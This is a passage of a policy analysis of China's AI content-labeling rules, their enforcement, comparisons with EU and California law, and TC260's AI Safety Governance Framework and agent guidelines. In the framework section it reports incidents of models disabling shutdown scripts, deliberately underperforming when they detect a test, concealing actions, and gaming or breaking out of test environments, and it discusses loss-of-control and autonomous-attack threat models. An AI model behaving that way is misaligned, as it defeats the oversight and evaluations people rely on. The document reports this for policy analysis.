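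A digital watermark, which hides a signal in the picture or sound itself, would usually be harder to remove. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The CAC said that watermarking media files and hiding labels inside text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. It chose cheap methods that every company could adopt within six months, so the labels are easier to lose.

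In August 2025, TC260 added six practice guides on metadata, metadata protection and detecting AI-generated content, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). The image guide explains how to embed the metadata fields in common formats such as JPEG and PNG, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*.

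Western companies mostly use different metadata. *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, notes that Google, Meta and Apple use IPTC's "Digital Source Type" property to identify AI-generated media. C2PA, an industry standard for signed metadata, is adopting the same property. A file can hold both kinds of metadata, but software that looks for only one will miss the other.

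### One video and four possible outcomes

Suppose a user named Lin asks an AI service for a video of a flooded subway station. When Lin exports it, the service prints "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames and sets the *Label* field in the file's metadata to 1. Lin then runs the video through an editing program that discards the metadata, and uploads the new copy to a short-video platform.

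The platform first checks the metadata for an AIGC entry. If there is none, it checks whether Lin declared the video as AI-made. If Lin didn't, it looks for the visible label or other traces of AI generation, such as distorted faces or a pattern that detection software recognizes. The notice depends on which check finds something.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video | *Label* value it records |
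|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the video as AI-generated (Lin uploaded the original export) | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata, but Lin declares the video | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces | The video is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice required | None |

In the first three cases the platform also writes its own name and a content number into the metadata.

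In the last and most serious case, Lin also cuts the first two seconds and the detection software finds nothing, so the video can circulate as real footage of a flood. Lin has broken the duty to declare the video AI-generated and, if the removal was malicious, the ban on deleting labels. But the platform may have complied with Article 6, because the Measures set no minimum accuracy for detection.

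In the second case, Lin knows that the video is AI-made and says so, but viewers learn only that it "may be". The wording is presumably cautious because the platform can't verify what users declare, and someone could declare real footage as AI-made to discredit it.

### Compliance and enforcement

The large companies made visible changes in time for the start date. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) describes several of these changes in a summary marked as AI-generated. Zhipu's chatbot displayed an "AI-generated" notice and added a disclaimer to text that users copied. Douyin told creators to declare their use of AI and said it would label suspected AI content itself.

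A national campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025, five months before the labeling rules took effect, and Shanghai's internet regulator used it to press more than 400 companies on labeling, according to *The Label Mandate*, a personal newsletter by jeffxiong.

In November 2025 the CAC issued its first round of penalties, against a group of apps. It summoned the companies, set deadlines for corrections and had apps taken offline. *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the faults. Some AI services had left out visible labels, while others showed them on screen but omitted them from exported files. Metadata was missing or in the wrong place. Some platforms never checked for metadata, or gave users no way to declare AI-made content.

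In February 2026 the authorities turned to the people posting unlabeled AI content, penalizing 13,421 accounts and removing more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reports that the content came from Weibo, Douyin, WeChat and other major platforms.

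In April the CAC named CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI for labeling failures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). All three belong to ByteDance, one of China's best-known technology companies and the owner of Douyin. The penalties were light for a company of that size. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, but no fine.

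The broader 2026 campaign against unfiled services also targeted weak labeling. According to the CAC's July statement on the campaign, Jiangsu province opened a channel for public complaints, with missing labels as one of five categories, and Huawei's new app store check covers labels as well as filings.

Since 14 June 2026, creators on the main short-video platforms have had to choose a content label before posting. According to a commentary by Zhang Xiaowen (2026), *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, "Contains AI-generated content" is one of six options. Xinhua reports that by 10 July the platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos for labeling violations and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times.

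These totals cover far more than AI. The CAC's published examples include actors who staged a hospital fundraising appeal and people who posed as delivery riders struggling to raise a child. Their offence was presenting invented stories as real, and the notice doesn't say they used AI. The regulator treats the AI label as one part of a larger effort to make people disclose fictional content.

None of these figures shows what share of AI-generated content has a label. According to Xinhua, China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025. The February campaign removed roughly one item for every 3,700 of those clips, and some of the items were probably text or images. The ratio could be this low because almost everyone complies or because the authorities find very little of the unlabeled content. Finding out would require checking the labels on a random sample of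 posts whose origin is known, and the regulators have published no such test.

There is also no official figure for how often labels get lost, but their design makes them easy to lose. A screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and cropping can remove a label from the corner. The standard contains no test of whether a label survives compression or conversion. According to jeffxiong, detection systems also sometimes flag work by human artists. Stricter detection would catch more unlabeled videos like Lin's, but it would also put more false notices on real photographs and drawings.

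### The European Union and California

China's rules took effect about 11 months before the main European and Californian duties were due to start. The EU's duties are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The requirement to mark output was extended on 2 December to systems already on the market, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

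California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026 and added separate duties for large platforms from 2027. The table shows California's amended dates.

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026 for AI providers; January 2027 for large platforms |
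| Hidden mark | Metadata required; watermark optional | Machine-readable mark required for text, images, audio and video | Required for images, audio and video from large providers |
| Visible label | Required where the public might be misled | Required for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | Provider must offer it as an option |
| Platforms | Must check uploads and attach one of three notices | No duty to check uploads under Article 50 | Must detect and display standard provenance data |
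| Maximum penalty | Depends on other laws | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

All three rely on hidden marks that software can read, but China imposes duties on more people, including ordinary users. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes exempts purely personal use. China also prescribes the exact metadata fields, while the EU sets a higher aim by requiring marks to be effective, interoperable and robust as far as technically feasible. However, 凤凰网 reports that common technical standards for marking and detection were still unfinished on the day the transition period ended. European companies are therefore less certain how to comply, and they also face much larger penalties.

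### Where the similarity comes from

China's labeling rules resemble other governments' laws rather than the four transition plans, none of which calls for content labels. Chinese experts have also made this comparison. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Bo, deputy director of a police ministry research institute, called labeling an international norm and cited texts from the EU, Australia, the United States and Britain. Some of these were only proposals, including the British bill. Huanqiu's expert commentary *专家解读|给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* (2025) adds California and South Korea and argues that all these governments aim to protect trustworthy information.

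Jin's list suggests that Chinese officials follow foreign legislation and like to present their own rules as part of a global trend, but it doesn't show that they copied anyone. China's deep synthesis rules came before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, although the European Commission's 2021 draft already included a duty to disclose deepfakes. A shared problem explains the similarity better than either side's influence, because convincing fakes became easy to make everywhere at about the same time.

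Geopolitechs describes Chinese cases that would be familiar to a European legislator. A fake picture of a child under rubble spread after the Tibet earthquake of January 2025, and videos using a cloned voice of Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, drew more than 120 million views. In March 2025 a man named Xu used an AI app to invent a story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune in Macau. Police announced Xu's eight-day detention on the same day the labeling Measures appeared, so they could already punish the rumor without a labeling rule.

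The labels address a shared problem but may not have exactly the same purpose. The CAC said the Measures should establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Article 12 asks services to share label information to help fight crime, and the police ministry is one of the four signatories. California's hidden mark also includes a unique identifier, so China's content number is not unusual in itself. But in China, real-name registration and the logs for unlabeled output could help officials trace a video to a person, whether a fraudster or a critic of the government.

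Labeled content is also still subject to China's content controls. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator began a campaign against AI-altered videos of classic television dramas, historical subjects and revolutionary figures. Seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos within a week, according to jeffxiong. The regulator objected to how the videos treated their subjects, so correct labels would probably not have prevented their removal.

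Labels could be a useful subject for talks between governments, even though they do nothing about dangerous capabilities. To create a common metadata format, engineers from rival countries would have to agree on technical details and test each other's systems.

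## The AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

China's filing and labeling rules do little about AI systems that could help someone build a weapon or that people could no longer switch off. The main Chinese document on those dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies have no legal duty to follow. TC260 has published it every September since 2024, during China's Cybersecurity Week.

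The latest version covers AI that improves itself, models that deceive their testers and models that resist being shut down. It also covers biased training data, robots that injure people and foreign export controls. The importance of the first three topics depends on how much weight they get relative to the rest of the text, and on what usually happens to TC260's recommendations.

### Who drafted each version

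TC260 released version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. The committee led the drafting and gathered comments from across the AI community, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework's stated aim was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international cooperation that Xi announced in 2023.

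Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025. This time the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organized the drafting, although the framework remained a TC260 technical document. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a broad group of contributors. Those acknowledged include Alibaba, Huawei, leading research laboratories and universities, and the technical organizations closest to the government.

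TC260 again organized the work on version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two other participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. TC260 and CNCERT also work under the CAC, so the regulator stayed closely connected to the drafting throughout, even though the lead drafter changed.

### How the framework is organized

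All three versions contain principles, classes of risk, technical countermeasures, governance measures and safety guidelines. The governance measures are for government and industry bodies as well as companies, and the guidelines are for people who build or use AI. Version 1.0 ends with a table that links each of its 26 risks to countermeasures.

Version 1.0's treatment of weapons misuse shows how its parts fit together. TC260 first warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In the technical countermeasures, it tells developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove features that people might abuse and get better at tracing how customers use a system. In the governance chapter, it recommends grading AI systems by risk and testing them accordingly. In the guidelines, it asks providers to report safety incidents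 to the authorities and to reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a product.

Some of the other links are weak. The measure the table lists for the use of AI in cyberattacks protects a model from tampering, but it would not stop a customer from using an intact model to attack someone else. The only technical countermeasure for AI that tries to seize control from humans is emergency controls on AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure. Those controls would not cover a model that escaped from a research laboratory, which is outside those sectors.

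Version 2.0 kept the structure but changed much of the content. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, the most important changes were finer risk classes and a system for grading risks. The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), builds on both.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
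| Risk classes | Inherent flaws; risks in use | Adds derivative risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies | Same three classes |
| Guidelines organized by | Audience: developers, providers, users in key sectors, general users | Stage in a system's life | Stage in a system's life |
| Grading of risks | Recommended, without a method | Three factors and five levels | Same three factors |
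| Main additions | None | Grading principles; principles for trustworthy AI | Appendix on managing agents |

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, for example by using software or making purchases. The appendix on them takes up nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages, far more than either of the other two appendices.

The governance chapter of version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the framework proposes that government improve the rules, standards and monitoring, while companies build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal.

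Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the state broadcaster that companies' own assessments would be combined with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If officials carried this out, it would address a weakness in the filing system, where developers largely assess their own models. But Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's support centre, said in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. These are fairly ordinary security tests, and tests for a model that hides its abilities would be harder to build.

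### Loss of control

Version 1.0 already described loss of control. The last risk it lists is that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. TC260 classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and family.

A year later, version 2.0 added a reason why loss of control could happen without much notice. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage saying that AI may make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what people expect. The rest of the passage repeats version 1.0's list almost word for word. Version 2.0 also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

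The new appendix on trustworthy AI gave this principle some practical content by calling for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These mechanisms work only if the AI system cannot disable them or persuade someone else to.

Two Chinese experts considered these additions central to version 2.0. Wang Yingchun, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Both were writing to explain and promote the document, so they had little reason to play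 down its novelty. Their commentaries are still evidence that the authorities accepted this reading.

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the next round of improvement faster. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will escape human foresight and control. Amodei's June essay lists the same process among its four dangers. ControlAI wants to ban AI that can improve other AI, but the preface proposes no limit on such research.

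Version 3.0 also treats some loss-of-control behavior as a present flaw in models. Under "behavior that departs from expectations", TC260 lists models that obtain permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, conceal their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box beside the list describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

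- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that would have shut them down.
- Some models recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done to get a better assessment.
- Some models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real outside systems.

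The box names no model or company. The detail about shutdown scripts closely matches an experiment on OpenAI's models that American researchers published in 2025, so the Chinese drafters were probably following Western safety research. Shared evidence like this is a plausible reason for the two sides to develop similar worries without copying each other's policies.

The second kind of incident is a problem for China's own rules because a filing depends on a model's answers to banks of test questions. A model that can recognize a test may answer differently once it is in public use. TC260 acknowledges that such behavior challenges the validity of safety evaluations in general, but the filing standard has no check for it.

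The move from the last entry among ethical risks to the first section on model flaws matters more than the stronger language. Engineers are expected to test for model flaws and fix them before release, whereas an ethical risk "in the future" can be left for further study.

### Agents in version 3.0

The attention to agents comes partly from the same worry. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts a China Central Television interview in which Wen Yuheng, an AI law specialist at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that AI had moved from answering questions to performing tasks. An agent's actions on a computer can now directly affect the physical world.

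TC260 divides the risks of agents into four types. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its bank account and asks it to pay suppliers.

1. Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login, or the company has given it authority to make much larger payments than it needs.
2. Reasoning and planning: the agent misreads "clear the overdue bills" and pays invoices that the company is disputing.
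3. Use of tools: an attacker tampers with the software that looks up bank details, and the agent sends money to the wrong account.
4. Memory: false information from an old email stays in the agent's notes and affects every later payment.

Most of these are familiar problems of computer security and poor supervision, and none requires an agent to seek power. They are still relevant to loss of control because limited permissions, good logs and a reliable way to interrupt an agent are useful whether it fails by accident or works against its users.

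### Weapons and cyberattacks

Version 2.0 describes weapons risks more specifically. It explains that models train on broad collections of text that may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up outside documents while it prepares an answer. Terrorists could use these abilities to design and make weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with dangerous uses.

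The main countermeasure they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0. But a model that was not trained on a dangerous paper can still retrieve it and explain it to a user. Preventing this would require controls on what the system can retrieve and tests of what it will explain, with specialists judging the answers.

Cyberattacks receive much more space in version 3.0. In 2024 TC260 described AI mainly as a tool that makes attackers more efficient, for instance by finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords or writing phishing emails. By 2026 the drafters had identified three problems:

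- People with little expertise can launch complex attacks through instructions in ordinary language, or even build autonomous cyberweapons and spread them.
- Defences that depend on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may stop working, and countries or organizations with weaker AI may fall behind.
- An agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack another system in order to complete it.

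In the last of these cases, there may be no human attacker to identify or deter. TC260 says advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks without help and have broken out of test environments. It adds that autonomous attacks could cause large incidents with no advance warning.

The Chinese and Western texts are now closest on cyberattacks. Amodei's proposal puts them first among the four dangers for mandatory testing, and the Chinese drafters describe much the same abilities. A government can worry about cyberattacks for traditional national security reasons without accepting any argument about superintelligence, so China would have good reason to test for hacking ability even if its officials thought loss of control was unlikely.

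### Open-source models

Version 1.0 treated open source almost entirely as a benefit. It recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms and developing chips and software jointly, to make the supply chain more secure. The closest thing to a warning was a short entry on how flaws in a foundation model can pass to products other developers build from it.

By September 2025 several Chinese companies were among the leading publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models. The drafters warned that defects could spread from a base model to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. They proposed only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which does not address criminals who make a model harmful on purpose.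 Sheehan and Singer find this remedy unsatisfying.

Version 3.0 explains the problem better. Someone who downloads an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix a fault in every copy. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a fuller text of the interview with Wen, quotes the presenter as saying that the new version also specifies prohibited acts for people who download and use open models. Because the framework is voluntary, any penalty would have to come from other laws, and the prohibitions would be hard to enforce against users abroad.

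In the same passage, TC260 criticizes closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It says that these models' safeguards follow opaque rules, that outsiders have difficulty auditing them, and that users cannot adjust them. These complaints are fair, but they also suit an industry that competes with American companies by releasing its models for free. Chinese developers have promoted open models partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

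The transition plans would put far more pressure on open release, because a regulator that can withdraw a model's licence or order its deletion, as ControlAI proposes, can do little about copies on thousands of private computers. TC260 now recognizes that a release is irreversible, but its general policy is still to encourage open source and manage the consequences.

### Catastrophic risk

Under the first principle of version 1.0, China was to take timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. Version 3.0 adds risks to the survival and development of humanity. Its opening statement of principles also calls for active study of agreed international norms on catastrophic AI risk.

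The commitment to "study" is cautious, and the principles do not define a catastrophe or specify what should happen if a developer's tests pointed to one. It is still useful to foreign negotiators, who can now cite an official Chinese text when proposing the subject for talks.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials and their advisers have not decided how important these risks are. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, summarized a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. The think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials hadn't made up their minds about it. Both assessments predate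 version 3.0, whose stronger wording may reflect a change of view since then.

### Innovation, illegal content and export controls

Only three of the 26 risks in version 1.0 correspond closely to the dangers in the transition plans: cyberattacks, weapons and uncontrollable AI. Others concern privacy, copyright, discrimination, unreliable answers and leaks of business secrets. Quoting only the passages about loss of control would give a misleading impression of the document.

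Version 3.0 also formally ranks innovation higher than most of the plans do. It keeps the earlier commitment to give development and security equal weight, then calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and ultimate goal. Officials could quote this language either to approve a risky product or to stop it. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

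The technical sections also deal with control of information. Where version 3.0 explains how attackers get past a model's guardrails, it names the output of illegal information as the harm. It also warns that bad training data may disturb the "alignment" of a model's values. Western researchers usually use that term for making AI do what its developers or users intend. In China, an aligned model must also give politically acceptable answers, as the filing tests require. Version 1.0 lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten and has a separate entry on cognitive warfare.

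A Western company and a Chinese regulator may therefore agree that models need stronger guardrails but want to block different outputs. Some of the engineering is the same, since a method that makes a model reliably refuse to explain nerve agents could probably also make it refuse to discuss a banned political event.

The disagreement over export controls is more direct. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 both accuse unnamed countries of using export restrictions to obstruct other countries' development and maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain. TC260 lists the resulting shortages of chips, software and tools as a safety risk. The obvious target is the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Two of the transition plans present those restrictions as protection. The Center for AI Safety's plan depends on them, and Amodei supports them.

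### Grading risks by use, intelligence and scale

Version 1.0 recommended grading AI systems but did not explain how. Version 2.0 bases the grade on what the system is used for, its level of intelligence, and how widely it operates. SESEC lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Safeguards should become stricter as the level rises. Each sector's regulators are supposed to adapt the scheme to their own field, since health and transport officials will worry about different failures.

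This table uses the example of an AI system that helps hospitals calculate doses of medicine. The grades are illustrative, because a health regulator would have to set the boundaries.

| How hospitals use the system | Use | Level of intelligence | Scale | Possible grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It suggests doses in one clinic, and a doctor approves each one | Medical | Limited: advice only | One clinic | Moderate |
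| It gives the same advice across the country | Medical | Limited: advice only | 400 hospitals | Considerable |
| It sets patients' drug pumps without approval | Medical | Higher: plans and acts alone | 400 hospitals | Major |

The same model could be used in every row. In the second row, a single error could affect thousands of patients before anyone notices the pattern. In the third, no doctor is there to catch an error before it affects the patient. If the hospitals used the system only to schedule cleaning, the grade would fall, even with the same intelligence and number of sites.

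This is a sensible way to regulate products. It focuses on places where mistakes would hurt people and avoids burdening a harmless application merely because it uses a powerful model. Discussing version 3.0, Wen similarly argues that safeguards should rise and fall with the level of risk found during innovation.

Frontier safety policies, in which developers publish commitments to manage dangerous capabilities, start from the model instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and describes capability thresholds as points at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3* identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so.

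For a biological weapon, for example, analysts might conclude that most amateurs fail at one difficult laboratory step. A model that could reliably guide them through that step would then reach the threshold, whether a hundred million people used it or only its developers did. DeepMind has separate sets of levels for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, where a model's aims conflict with its developers'. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

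The hospital system would probably never reach one of DeepMind's levels, even if it set every drug pump in the country, because the model would have no unusual ability to make weapons, hack computers or resist control. Its errors could still kill people, and the Chinese grading scheme is better suited to that danger.

The opposite is true of a very capable model that a company uses only for its own research. Its use looks harmless and its scale is tiny, so two of the three Chinese factors would tend to lower its grade. The third, level of intelligence, would raise the grade, but it is not tied to a specific ability such as designing a pathogen. A regulator could correct for this by giving the top grade to any extremely capable model, regardless of use or scale. Without such a rule, the scheme could give its lowest grades to the systems of most concern in the transition plans.

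Neither approach has the force of law by itself. DeepMind can revise the thresholds it wrote, and sector regulators may or may not adopt TC260's scheme.

### Whether the framework predicts future rules

Version 3.0 is not mandatory, but Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. That gives companies a reason to read it carefully. The evidence is mixed on whether the framework also indicates which binding rules will come next.

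Sheehan and Singer make the best case that the framework will lead to binding rules. They compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. Within four months of releasing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. TC260 publishes the framework and also writes the standards, so its members have the opportunity and a reason to turn the guidance into standards.

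Sheehan and Singer also argue that the intended audience is mainly Chinese. The CAC could have presented version 2.0 at the United Nations General Assembly, which met the following week, but it chose a domestic event. A document written for ministries, standards bodies and companies is more likely to guide their work than one written to impress diplomats. However, every version supports China's international AI initiative, and TC260 provides official English translations. They accept that the framework has some diplomatic purpose, as an example for other countries, but don't think it is meant to lead to a particular treaty.

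Geopolitechs explains the annual updates differently. Since issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC has been in no hurry to make more binding rules, and TC260's framework keeps the agency influential in the meantime. On this view, the framework partly replaces new rules by letting officials respond to each year's advances without deciding which companies must do what.

Version 1.0 both anticipated later rules and described work already in progress. In September 2024, TC260 used it to recommend explicit and implicit labels for AI output, and a mandatory labeling standard followed six months later. But China had required labels since 2022, and the CAC published a draft of the new labeling rules five days after version 1.0 appeared.

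A second recommendation from the same chapter has had less effect. TC260 proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in particular industries. This is the closest the 2024 text comes to the licences in the transition plans. The threshold would require powerful systems to register whether or not the public can use them. TC260 did not suggest a figure for it, and two years later the filing system still has no such threshold.

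The 2025 filing standard dropped the earlier guide's warning about weapons and AI that deceives or copies itself, although version 1.0 of the framework had already described AI trying to seize control. The same committee worked on both the standard and the framework.

The labeling recommendation succeeded in an area where a legal duty, a responsible agency and a workable method already existed. Registering models by capability would need a new legal basis, a way to measure "reasoning capacity" and access to unreleased models. The framework is therefore a fairly good guide to which existing duties TC260 will soon specify in more detail, but a much weaker guide to whether Beijing will create new powers over frontier models.

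By that measure, some recommendations in version 3.0 have better prospects than others. Permissions, logs and secure tools for agents fit easily into China's cybersecurity system, and companies have commercial reasons to want common standards for them. Testing whether models conceal their abilities or resist shutdown would be a larger step. Regulators would need evaluators who can detect the behavior, a rule on what happens when a model fails the test, and the authority to examine a model before a company offers it to the public.

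## Standards and rules that follow from the framework

Between September 2025 and July 2026, Chinese authorities developed the framework's subjects further in five other documents and projects. These build on the framework's first two versions, since version 3.0 came out after all of them. A warning in the framework has become a duty only if one of these instruments requires a company to act and an official can act against a company that refuses.

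| Instrument | Date | Status | Addressee | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's emergency-response guide | September 2025 | Final, voluntary | Providers of generative AI services | Response plans, monitoring, reports to regulators |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding law | The state | Support for AI, ethics rules, oversight of risks |
| Joint guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Final, below the rank of a departmental rule | Mainly developers | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior |
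| TC260's grading standard | 15 July 2026 | Draft | Developers and operators of AI applications | Method for sorting applications into five risk levels |
| MIIT-backed safety benchmark | 13 July 2026 | Under construction | Companies with generative models | Tests for 31 risks |

Only the Cybersecurity Law has the force of law, and its AI article gives duties to the government, not to companies.

### Planning for AI emergencies

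TC260 released a draft of its emergency-response guide in December 2024 and the final text in September 2025. By then, Xi had called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI at an April 2025 Politburo study session, and the February 2025 National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) cite both in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* and conclude that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. The list is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it also includes network data security, and most data leaks are not catastrophic.

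The guide is one of a series of "practice guides", which TC260 describes as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and explain how to use them. According to AI Safety in China, it covers three broad types of incident: harmful content, data security failures, and attacks on the AI system. Providers grade an incident from level 4 (general) to level 1 (especially major) by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss, and the harm to society. For example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is a level 1 incident, while a mass leak of sensitive personal data is level 2.

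If a chatbot starts showing users other people's medical questions, the provider's monitoring system should raise an automatic alert, and its incident response team should grade the leak, probably at level 2 if it affects many people. The team then suspends the service or retrains the model, notifies the regulator, and afterwards audits what went wrong and updates its plans. The guide is voluntary, so any legal duty to notify the regulator would have to come from other cybersecurity rules.

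The guide hardly covers frontier risks. Its examples of harmful content include a model that shares hacking techniques, but AI Safety in China found nothing in it on loss of control or on other dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A trained team and a direct line to the regulator would still help a company cope with such an emergency. But suspending a service, the guide's main way of containing an incident, would do little to stop a model that had already copied itself to someone else's servers.

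### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved the amended Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It will also improve ethics guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

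Article 20 is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. AI Safety in China therefore treats it as a policy signal that creates no new obligations for developers. It may matter more later, because the CAC and MIIT could cite it as the legal basis for rules on monitoring AI risks. But it seems too general to support a demanding duty, such as a test before training begins.

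### The agent guidelines

Regulators acted faster on agents, after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, caused visible trouble. It spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. On 5 February MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In March the emergency response centre CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (Chinese users call running the agent "raising lobsters"). Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators also restricted OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

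The CAC issued its joint guidelines on agents in May, about three months after the first warning. According to The Straits Times, they call on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

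In that context, the phrase probably refers to an agent that goes wrong while carrying out a task, such as deleting a mailbox, rather than an AI that tries to seize power. The safeguards still overlap, because a developer that can reliably interrupt an agent in the middle of a task has part of what it would need if a more capable system resisted. But "improve your ability" is hard to enforce because it sets no level that a developer must reach. Chinese standards also allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments. Amodei has proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, but Beijing has not.

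TC260 published a 90-page report on agents this spring that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are operational, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In July the committee opened a two-week consultation on a guide to secure interaction between agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*.

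### The draft grading standard

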